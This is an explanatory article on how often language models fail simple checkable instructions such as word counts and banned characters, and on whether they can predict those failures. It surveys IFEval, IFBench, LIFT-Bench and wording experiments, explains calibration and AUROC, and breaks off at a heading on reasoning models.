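# Whether language models know when they will fail a simple instruction

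## Simple instructions and what it means to know one's limits

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in response to written requests. People use them to draft letters, summaries and code, and often include simple requirements about form, such as a length limit or a word that must appear. Models meet most of these requirements but miss some, and a miss can be hard to notice because the text usually still reads well.

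Suppose a user types, "Describe the Moon in exactly twelve words. Include the word 'tides'. Do not use commas." The model answers, "The Moon pulls the tides and lights our darkest nights with borrowed sunlight." The answer reads decently, includes "tides" and has no commas, but it is thirteen words long, one too many.

Each of the three requirements is a *constraint*, meaning a single requirement on the form or content of an answer. A *checker* is a program that decides whether a text meets a constraint. To check the word count, it can split the sentence at the spaces and compare the number of pieces with twelve. To check the other two, it searches for a word and a punctuation mark. None of these steps assesses style, so the quality of the sentence doesn't indicate whether it will pass. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives a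 similar example, a request for a brief summary of the solar system that names no planets. "Objects in space around a star" is vague but obeys the rule, while a more informative sentence that mentions Earth and Mars breaks it.

### Easy to understand, easy to check, easy to carry out

An instruction counts as simple here if a person understands it at once and a program can check whether it was followed. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) call such instructions "verifiable" in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, and built the IFEval test from 25 types of them, including word counts, required keywords and a ban on commas. A request for a funny tone doesn't count as simple because, although everyone understands it, readers will disagree about whether a given text is funny.

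Whether a response counts as compliant always depends on how the checker defines compliance, and checkers make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with a set phrase. If the model puts the phrase in bold, the formatting marks can make a naive text search reject an answer that most people would accept. Word counts also vary between checkers, because a program that splits text only at spaces counts a hyphenated compound as one word, while a program that also splits at hyphens counts it as two.

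An instruction that is simple by this definition can still be hard to carry out. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally" followed instructions not to use em dashes, news that Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported with some amusement. Anyone can understand that rule, and a checker only has to look for a single character, but it took the company years to get ChatGPT to follow it.

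OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), from a product launch the same month, gives a second example. It shows an exchange in which a user tells the older GPT-5 always to respond with six words. GPT-5 acknowledges the rule in exactly six words. When the user asks where to travel, it suggests Japan in a six-word question but then continues for several more sentences. When the user asks why, it answers in six words again. The model had restated the rule correctly and could evidently write six-word sentences, but it did not stop after the first one in its travel answer. OpenAI chose this exchange to advertise the newer model, which keeps to six words throughout, so it illustrates a kind of failure but doesn't show how common that failure was.

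*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between stating a rule and using it. It asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but when asked to produce an example of a concept they had defined correctly, under stated conditions, they failed 40% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that do not fit it, and then seems to recognise that they do not rhyme. These models are old, and constructing a game with a dominant strategy is harder than leaving out commas, so the 40% does not estimate how often current models fail simple instructions such as word counts. But the result means that a model's correct restatement of a rule is only weak evidence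 that its text will follow the rule.

Newer models do well on simple constraints. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured 95.9% accuracy for GPT-5 on IFEval. But users have difficulty telling which answers are among the 4.1% that fail.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. No list of whole words could be complete (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*), so developers use an algorithm that picks out frequent chunks, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Models receive "strawberry" as chunks, not separate letters, and until recently they miscounted its r's. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of three-quarters of a word per token.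 By that estimate, twelve words are about sixteen tokens, but spelling, capitals and even a leading space change the number, so a word limit does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens.

*CharBench* (2025), which tests models on counting and locating letters inside words, reports that earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about the role of tokens in these failures. In its own results on locating a letter, performance correlated most strongly with the length of the token that contained the letter.

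The model writes from left to right. At each step, it takes the request and everything written so far as input, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. It does not go back to change a token in the answer. Some constraints on the Moon sentence suit this procedure better than others. The model can avoid commas by passing over one character at every step, and it can include "tides" by writing the word once, anywhere. The word count depends on where the sentence ends, and the model has to prepare that ending several words ahead. Once "borrowed" is the twelfth word, the sentence needs a thirteenth to be grammatical.

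A language model usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Researchers can therefore compare the model's stated probability of success on a request with how often it succeeds.

Many current models also produce *reasoning*, which is text a model writes for itself before its answer and can use to draft, count and revise. OpenAI charges customers for these tokens, but its interface does not display them as part of the answer. Reasoning loosens the left-to-right limit because the model can revise a thirteen-word draft before it answers. It also makes it harder to find out what a model can predict about itself.

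### Three senses of knowing

Whether a model "knows" that it will break the twelve-word limit can mean several things, and researchers test them with different experiments.

In *advance prediction*, a model states the probability that it will succeed before it writes anything. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes this "in-advance" confidence from "after-the-fact" confidence and notes that in-advance confidence has been studied much less. Advance prediction matters most when a failed attempt has serious consequences, since a warning leaves time to drop the task or change it. If a model drafts the whole answer in hidden reasoning before it states a probability, it is assessing a draft rather than making a prediction. For that reason, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero in their tests on single-step coding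 tasks.

In an *after-the-fact rating*, the model reads the thirteen words of its answer and estimates how likely they are to meet the instruction. This should be easier, since the model can check the answer by counting carefully. But the rating may also reflect how good the sentence is, a confusion that Heo and colleagues examined in self-rating experiments on IFEval.

A model's internal *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a request, may also carry a signal of coming failure that doesn't appear in its output. Researchers can record activations for many requests, note which attempts succeeded, and train a small classifier, or *probe*, to predict success from the activations alone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that estimate a model's success on mathematics and coding problems using activations from before the first token of output. This is "knowing"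 only in a loose sense, because the information is available to someone with access to the model's internals but doesn't help a person in a chat window unless it affects what the model writes.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might predict that it will write twelve words, write thirteen, and then correctly report the error when the user asks for a count. A probe might have flagged the same request as risky even though the model stated 95% confidence. Accurate ratings after the fact are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict its failures in advance, and a probe that detects likely failures does not make the model's stated confidence reliable.

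### How to score confidence

Once a model has assigned probabilities to its attempts, there are two separate things to measure. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. What psychologists call *metacognitive sensitivity* is whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

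*Overconfidence* is the simplest sign of poor calibration. It is average predicted success minus actual success, when the difference is positive. With $p_i$ for the probability stated on attempt $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the difference over $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

If a model predicts a 90% chance of success on each of 10 instructions but follows only 7, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, the difference between its average prediction of 90% and its success rate of 70%.

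The usual measure of the second property is the *AUROC*, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs of one success and one failure. If the model states 90% every time, all 21 pairs tie and the AUROC is 10.5/21, or 0.5, the same as guessing.

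If the model now predicts 95% for the seven instructions it follows and 85% for the three it fails, the success has the higher number in all 21 pairs, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. The average prediction is (7 × 95 + 3 × 85)/10 = 92%, so overconfidence rises to 22 points. The AUROC can be perfect despite this overconfidence because it depends only on ranking, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It would still be 1 if the predictions were 20% and 10%.

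That paper also uses a stricter measure of calibration, the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by stated confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the second case, the seven successes have a gap of 5 points and the three failures a gap of 85, so the error is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 85 = 29 points. This is higher than the overconfidence of 22 points because slight underconfidence on the successes no longer cancels part of the error on the failures.

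| What the model states (7 of 10 met) | Average prediction | Overconfidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 90% | 20 points | 20 points | 0.5 |
| 95% for successes, 85% for failures | 92% | 22 points | 29 points | 1 |
| 70% for all ten | 70% | none | none | 0.5 |
| 100% for successes, 0% for failures | 70% | none | none | 1 |

The third row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user find the three answers that need fixing. The second row would help a great deal if the user had learned from past results that 85% from this model means failure. A newcomer would read 85% as "probably fine" and be wrong about all three answers. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between poor calibration, which leads users to misread a confidence score, and zero sensitivity, which makes the score uninformative.

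Measured AUROC values mostly fall between the extremes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) treats 0.5 to 0.7 as low to marginal ability and anything above 0.7 as moderate to high, though other papers may use different cutoffs. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) separately scores models' confidence before and after answering. One model scored 0.661 before and 0.762 after, while another scored 0.813 before and 0.772 after. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) rates models' sensitivity as generally weak to moderate in the work it covers, and cites a study in which long reasoning improved performance but hindered accurate self-assessment.

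Comparisons between models need care because sensitivity depends partly on skill at the task itself. A model can score higher because it performs the task better, even if its self-assessment is no better. AUROC is also hard to estimate when a model rarely fails. IFEval has 541 prompts, and at GPT-5's accuracy about 22 of them end in failure, so its AUROC would depend on how its confidence in those 22 answers compares with its confidence in the rest. For a model that never failed, AUROC would be undefined.

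## How often models comply when a program checks the text

Most estimates of how often models miss simple instructions come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A researcher sends every prompt to a model, runs that prompt's checkers on the answer and counts the passes. No person has to read the answers, so the test is easy to repeat on each new model. But a useless answer passes if it meets the constraints.

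### IFEval and its four scores

Zhou and colleagues published IFEval in November 2023, and it became the most popular test of this kind. They wrote each of its 541 prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to an ordinary task. Random choice can produce absurd combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than twenty words, so they used a language model to find these and removed them. They also had the prompts rephrased so that a good score would not depend on one wording, then edited each prompt by hand.

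IFEval's 25 constraint types include writing entirely in lowercase, using a given letter a set number of times, adding a postscript and ending with an exact phrase. A sample prompt on the UK government's documentation page *IFEval* forbids commas, asks for at least three highlighted sections and sets a word count, so three checkers run on the answer.

Some of these constraints are easy to meet by accident. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples asks who built the first artificial ice rink and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives a name, a city and a year. A model that ignored the limit would still pass, so a compliance rate includes cases where the constraint did not affect the text.

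IFEval has two ways of deciding whether an answer passes. *Strict* scoring runs the checker on the answer exactly as the model wrote it. *Loose* scoring also runs it on versions with the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. Including the original, this gives eight versions, and the answer passes if any of them does.

Suppose a model answers a request for a twelve-word sentence about the Moon with "Sure, here it is:" on one line and a correct twelve-word sentence on the next. Strict scoring counts sixteen words and fails the response. Loose scoring deletes the first line and passes it, and most users would probably agree with that result. But loose scoring can also pass responses that break the instruction. If a user asks for at most fifty words and gets a ten-word opening line followed by forty-five more words, loose scoring deletes the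 opening line and passes the response. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

There are also two ways to count compliance. The score *per instruction* is the share of all constraints that the model meets. The score *per prompt* is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint. An answer that meets two of three constraints gets two-thirds credit per instruction and none per prompt.

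IFEval has four scores because answers can be judged strictly or loosely, and results can be counted per instruction or per prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of instructions under strict scoring but satisfied every instruction in only 76.89% of prompts. Under loose scoring, the figures were 85.37% and 79.30%. The same answers can therefore score from about 77% to 85%, so an "IFEval score" means little unless its publisher specifies which of the four it is. The strict score per prompt is usually the most relevant for someone who needs the whole request followed.

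### How misses add up

The gap between the two ways of counting grows with the number of constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, and a miss on one makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely, the probability that it meets all $n$ is

$$p^n .$$

If a model meets each of five constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. Nearly one answer in four then breaks at least one constraint.

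| Each constraint met | All of 3 met | All of 5 met | All of 10 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% of the time | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% of the time | 97% | 95% | 90% |

In practice, misses are rarely independent. If they tend to fall in the same answers, more answers are fully correct. With five constraints each met 95% of the time, the share of fully correct answers can range from 75%, when no two misses fall in the same answer, to 95%, when all the misses fall together. Independence gives 77%, which is near the bottom of that range and so a conservative estimate. But the formula gives too high a figure if adding a constraint makes the others harder to meet. For instance, a ban on commas may force a model to restructure a sentence that it would otherwise have ended at the right word. The 95% measured for each constraint alone then no longer applies.

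GPT-4's results roughly fit the simple formula. Given 83.57% compliance per instruction, the formula predicts full compliance on 84% of prompts with one constraint, 70% with two and 58% with three. The measured rate of full compliance was 76.89%, within the range expected for a test that mixes all three kinds of prompt.

With more constraints, full compliance can become rare. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on prompts with up to five constraints each. The best, Qwen-72B, met every constraint in 26% of its answers, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B did so in 21%. Of all the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would do better.

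### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some small enough to run on a laptop. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, and that the scores overstated how well models follow instructions in general. They built IFBench to test this.

IFBench has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. Most prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its prompt. The constraints came from users' accounts of what they had tried with models and from the researchers, who kept only those a short program could check. Some are ordinary, such as keeping the answer within a range of word counts or starting it with a verb. Others are puzzles, such as using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, writing every third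 word in French, or making each sentence two words longer than the one before.

Scores on the new test were much lower. Pyatkin and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives results for two models on both tests.

| Score (%) | GPT-4.1, IFEval | GPT-4.1, IFBench | DeepSeek-V3.2, IFEval | DeepSeek-V3.2, IFBench |
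|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt, strict | 87.8 | 38.7 | 86.4 | 39.7 |
| Per prompt, loose | 91.2 | 43.8 | 90.5 | 43.5 |
| Per instruction, strict | 91.1 | 42.1 | 90.8 | 42.3 |
| Per instruction, loose | 93.2 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 46.8 |

On the strict score per prompt, GPT-4.1 drops by 49 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 47. On IFBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 leads on both strict scores, but GPT-4.1 leads on both loose ones.

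A drop of this size does not prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose challenging constraints. A model trained on neither test would probably also fail more often on prime-length words than on a ban on commas. Pyatkin and colleagues offer two more direct pieces of evidence for their suspicion. They cite Nvidia's technical report for its Nemotron-4 340B model, which describes generating training data from IFEval's list of constraint types. They also tested models on constraint types used in training, changing only the numbers. For example, they trained a small model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower than a model trained on the same range as the test. So even for a familiar constraint, some of what the model had learned was specific to the numbers used in training.

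A high IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow constraints outside the benchmark's 25 types. A low IFBench score is also weak evidence that a model will fail everyday requests. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived", and some conflict with the task. They give the example of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice. A model that repeats an ingredient's name fails that check but probably writes a better recipe.

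The scores also vary by type of constraint. Before special training, Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model also from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), met 94% of IFEval's format constraints but 69% of its length constraints. On IFBench it met 45% of counting constraints, 13% of sentence constraints and 7% of word-choice constraints, which include using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. Such rules apply to every word, so a single slip fails the whole answer. The model is small and old, but the pattern fits the idea that it is hard to plan a text's length while writing it from left to right.

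### Scores in 2026

Models improved quickly on IFBench. In May, Ai2 (2026) published scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 77.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Anthropic's leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

The models rank differently in general ability. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combined IFBench with tests of other skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and three points behind GPT-5.5. On IFBench alone, it was at least 17 points behind both. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers put much of their training effort into coding and tool use because gains there carry over to other tasks. Following exact instructions is a narrower skill that rarely improves as a by-product.

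Jackson's explanation is an informed opinion, but other evidence fits it. Scores cluster by developer, as they would if each company's training methods mattered more than the size of the model. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, at 78.0%, scored slightly above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Pyatkin and colleagues showed that the skill can improve even when other abilities don't. They trained a version of Tülu 3 by rewarding it whenever a checker passed its answer, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell slightly, and its score on a test of overall answer quality fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

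Small differences between models' scores mean little on a test of this size. Artificial Analysis runs 294 IFBench questions five times each and averages the results, according to its methodology page. If those questions were a random sample of all such requests, a score near 80% would have a margin of error of up to about 4.6 points. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5 differ by only somewhat more than this margin, but GPT-5.5 and the Claude models differ by far more.

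In the May article, Ai2 presented IFBench as not yet saturated, meaning it could still distinguish strong models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index "due to saturation", but said it would keep running the test on new models. In late November, the company's page *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first, at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. All three models had been released by June, so the best score had risen by less than half a point in six months.

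A test can stop separating the best models long before any of them reaches 100%. The remaining 17% may be prompts that are still too hard, but it may also include answers that a person would accept and a checker rejects. Several IFBench constraints are hard for programs to check as well as for models to follow. A checker that counts syllables or people's names has to rely on word lists or other software that makes mistakes.

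Hong and colleagues measured how often such checkers are wrong, although for a different set of constraints. They had a language model write about 1,000 checkers for their training data, had people correct faulty code, and found that 96.3% of the final versions were accurate. At that rate, a prompt with five constraints has a 17% chance of being scored with at least one faulty checker. A faulty checker doesn't misjudge every answer, but errors on this scale would matter when the leading models are within a point of each other.

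### When a rule covers the whole text

IFEval and IFBench apply every constraint to the whole answer. In longer documents, people often want a rule to apply to only one part, such as a French summary at the end of an English report. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues compare the two situations in *LIFT*, using a test called LIFT-Bench, published in October 2026.

In each of its 784 tasks, a model must write a document on a topic from Wikipedia. In the *structured* tasks, the prompt gives an outline and attaches constraints to individual sections. For example, one task requires a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships whose first section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain where the championships came from. The checkers for these constraints test only that section. The *flat* tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole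 text.

In LIFT-Bench, programs check the outline, language, letter case, word counts and number of emoji. A second language model judges whether the text covers the required content and whether its tables, lists and code meet the request. The score is a weighted average over constraints, so a document that breaks one rule of twenty still scores about 0.95. LIFT-Bench scores therefore look higher than the all-or-nothing scores on IFBench, and the two are not comparable.

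Goldstein and colleagues ran each task eight times on 17 models. The table shows the average scores of nine.

| Model | Structured tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
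| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5's score falls from 0.96 to 0.71 on flat tasks, where constraints cover the whole text. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, matches it on these tasks, and no model scores above 0.85 on either of the two sets of them. Flat tasks are harder for most models even though they contain far fewer constraints. Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model but one still did significantly worse on the flat ones.

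Goldstein and colleagues point out that in a flat task the model has to satisfy every constraint at once in the same text. The length of that text may also matter, because a model has more chances to break an all-capitals rule in a whole document than in one section. When a rule matters in only one part of a long document, users may therefore get better results by naming that part in the request.

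The structured tasks also test whether constraints interfere with one another. The formula for independent misses assumes they don't. The researchers kept the number of constraints on one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document, in steps. Each step lowered GPT-5.5's score on the unchanged section by about 1.5% and GPT-5 nano's by about 5.5%. So distant constraints interfere only slightly for strong models. The number of constraints still matters when all of them must be met. If 0.96 were GPT-5.5's success rate on each constraint and its misses were independent, it would meet all twenty constraints in a document only 44% of the time.

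Strong models rarely fail to follow the outline, use the right number of emoji or cover the required content. Their scores differ most on tables, lists, code and letter case. On code, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. Of these four weaker areas, only letter case is a simple instruction that a program checks, and GPT-5 nano did especially badly on it. Scores in the other three depend on the judging model.

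That judge is too lenient. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on 305 answers. It rejected only 6 of the 227 answers that people accepted, but it accepted 45 of the 78 that people rejected. Its F1 score, with acceptances and rejections weighted equally, was 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement). The scores for content, tables, lists and code are therefore probably too high. LIFT-Train, the training set that accompanies the benchmark, uses the same scoring method to reward models.

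### What an average leaves out

A single compliance rate combines requests that differ greatly in difficulty, partly because some rules go against what the model would do anyway. ChatGPT's long trouble with avoiding em dashes is a familiar example. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, which write and edit software under a list of rules. All 12 did worse on rules that opposed their usual habits than on the rules as a whole, by an average of 5.8 points, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain because a language model helped judge most of the results. Users often add a rule to stop something the model keeps doing, and for that kind of rule the average overstates how often models comply.

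How well a model could predict its failures also depends on how they are spread across prompts, which an average doesn't show. GPT-5.5's 75.9% on IFBench could mean that it has about a three-in-four chance of success on every prompt, or that it always succeeds on 223 of the 294 prompts and always fails on the other 71. In the first case, the prompt can't be used to tell which attempts will fail, so advance predictions could do no better than an AUROC of 0.5. In the second, a model that recognised the 71 difficult prompts could reach an AUROC of 1.

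Pyatkin and colleagues tested older open models and found that most of them succeeded on the same easy prompts and failed on the same hard ones. This suggests that part of the risk of failure comes from the request itself and is, in principle, predictable.

None of these benchmarks measures the model's confidence, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they predict their own failures.

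## The same requirement in different words

A benchmark usually words each constraint in only one way, but users who want the same thing rarely type the same sentence. To test whether such differences matter, researchers use a matched design, in which they keep the task, model and checker fixed, change the wording of the constraint or one small detail, and compare the compliance rates. If the rate falls by more than chance would explain, the change caused it.

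### Ten related prompts

Dong and colleagues built a test called IFEval++ by giving each of IFEval's 541 prompts nine "cousin prompts". The cousins come in three kinds, and a language model wrote three of each. One IFEval prompt, for example, asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. The first kind of cousin rephrases the request. The second adds a compatible requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs, which the checker ignores. The third changes a detail, here from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and the checker's setting changes to match. A second model, given the checkers' code, screened out contradictory or unscorable prompts. In a trial on 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it missed three.

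A model gets credit for a case only if it passes the original prompt and all nine cousins. Dong and colleagues call this score *reliable@k*, where $k$ is the number of related prompts. For one case with answers $y_1, \ldots, y_k$, it is

$$\text{reliable@}k = \mathbb{I}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{pass}(y_j) = k\right),$$

where $\text{pass}(y_j)$ is 1 if answer $j$ meets the constraints and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all 541 cases, with $k = 10$.

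Reliable@10 is a demanding standard because a model that passes each of ten prompts 97% of the time, independently, passes all ten only $0.97^{10} \approx 74\%$ of the time. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest drops were 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and 54.7% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Rankings also changed, with Google's Gemma 3 27B rising from 17th of 26 open models on IFEval to seventh on reliable@10.

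Some of each drop comes from having ten chances to fail. To estimate how much, Dong and colleagues gave four open models each original prompt ten times. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the prompts on a single attempt and 85.6% on all ten attempts. When the ten attempts used different cousin prompts instead, it passed all ten in 71.0% of cases. So about 15 points of the 21-point drop came from differences between the prompts. The repeated runs also used more random sampling than the main test, so if anything they overstate the part due to chance.

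Rewording alone lowered scores the least. When the score covered only the original prompt and its three rewordings, GPT-5 got 90.4% and Llama 3.3 70B got 88.9%. With three added requirements instead, they got 86.5% and 80.0%. These drops are not only due to wording, because an extra requirement gives the model more to plan even if the checker doesn't score it.

The type of constraint mattered a lot. Across six strong models, compliance with a request for a title fell only from 99% on single prompts to 96% on all ten. Compliance with a request to write entirely in capitals fell from 80% to 39%, and compliance with word limits fell from 90% to 63%. On word limits, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%.

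A small change in a number can turn a pass into a failure. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts with word limits and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around", which made 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail in many cases, even though any answer that met the first limit would also meet the second. The larger Qwen3-32B was also unstable, and both models had the most trouble with "around".

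### A word count requested in several ways

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, changed only the sentence that states the constraint, whereas a cousin prompt can differ from its original in several ways at once. Their test, WISE, has 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They sent every request to 13 models, three times in each wording, and counted words by splitting the whole answer at spaces.

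The table gives average compliance for eleven of the models. Zhan and colleagues left out two Gemini models whose recorded answers were about three words long whatever the target, possibly because of a fault in data collection.

| Instruction | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
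| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

All six sentences require the same thing, but the models scored more than 20 points lower with the last one than with the plain instruction. Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because the models did as well with "Do not fail to answer" as with "Answer". The last sentence is also longer than the plain one and puts the number at the end. Zhan and colleagues tested these two features separately on nine of the models, using positively worded sentences.

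| Instruction (compliance, %) | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9 | 80.7 | 49.3 | 58.3 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2 | 64.3 | 34.7 | 55.0 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7 | 35.7 | 21.7 | 56.7 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8 | 83.0 | 5.0 | 42.0 |

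On average, the longer sentence lowered scores by about 7 points and the sentence with the number at the end lowered them by 18, nearly as much as "avoid". But the effects differed greatly between models. Putting the number at the end more than halved the score of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no trouble with "avoid". GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly on both.

Zhan and colleagues also tried four more wordings that told models to avoid or exclude other lengths, and all four scored below the plain instruction. The worst, "Use no word count except N", scored 18.7% and sometimes made models answer in a word or two. Asked for five words on the largest planet, DeepSeek Chat wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the plain instruction and just "Jupiter" under this one. Answers could also be too long. Under "avoid", Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the same sentence but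 added a pointless sixth word, "here".

Of the eleven rewordings, the three that keep the phrase "exactly N words" stayed within 7 points of the plain instruction, and the eight that drop it fell by 8.6 to 30.5 points. Perhaps the phrase is common in training data and the alternatives are rare. Zhan and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of the phrase, though, and the pattern was found afterwards in only eleven sentences, so it needs a separate experiment.

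The wording also affects which model ranks first. Under "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped places compared with the plain instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. Some swaps happen by chance. When Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction twice, 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order. The 24.1% is well above that rate, but the new wording with the smallest effect reversed only 7.4% of pairs, which chance could easily produce.

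Wording mattered for other constraints as well. When six models had to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance was 77.4% with positive wording and 44.3% with "avoid" wording, mostly because models left the word out. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the gap was smaller, with 89.4% compliance for the positive wording and 80.6% for the "avoid" wording.

### Misread instructions and strict checkers

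The models' lower scores would be less surprising if people also read the odd sentences differently, so five people judged whether the plain instruction and five of the avoiding or excluding forms each required exactly N words. For every form, at least 90% of the judgments were yes. All twenty judgments of "Your answer should have no length other than N words" were yes, as were all twenty of the plain instruction, but models still complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain instruction. Of the six sentences in the first table, people rated only the plain one and the last. The other four hardly seem ambiguous.

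Another possibility is that rigid scoring exaggerates the effect. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this for tests of knowledge and reasoning in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 prompt formats. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across formats under traditional automatic scoring. Nearly all of that variation disappeared when a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

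The objection is good for questions with a right answer, where a correct reply can take many forms. It is much weaker for word counts. "Jupiter" is a correct answer about the largest planet, but it is not five words long, and a more lenient judge would only hide the failure. The objection does apply to one of WISE's results. Zhan and colleagues asked for an answer in JSON, a data format, with nothing around it, and "avoid" wording raised compliance from 13.1% to 20.6%. Most answers failed because they couldn't be read as JSON. In the published examples, the models had written a valid object but wrapped it in the marks that display code. Many users would accept that, although a program expecting only JSON would not.

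Averages can also stay stable while results on individual questions change. In Hua and colleagues' check by human raters, 73% of questions got the same verdict in all 12 formats. For the other 27%, at least one format changed whether the answer was right.

### Models that reason first

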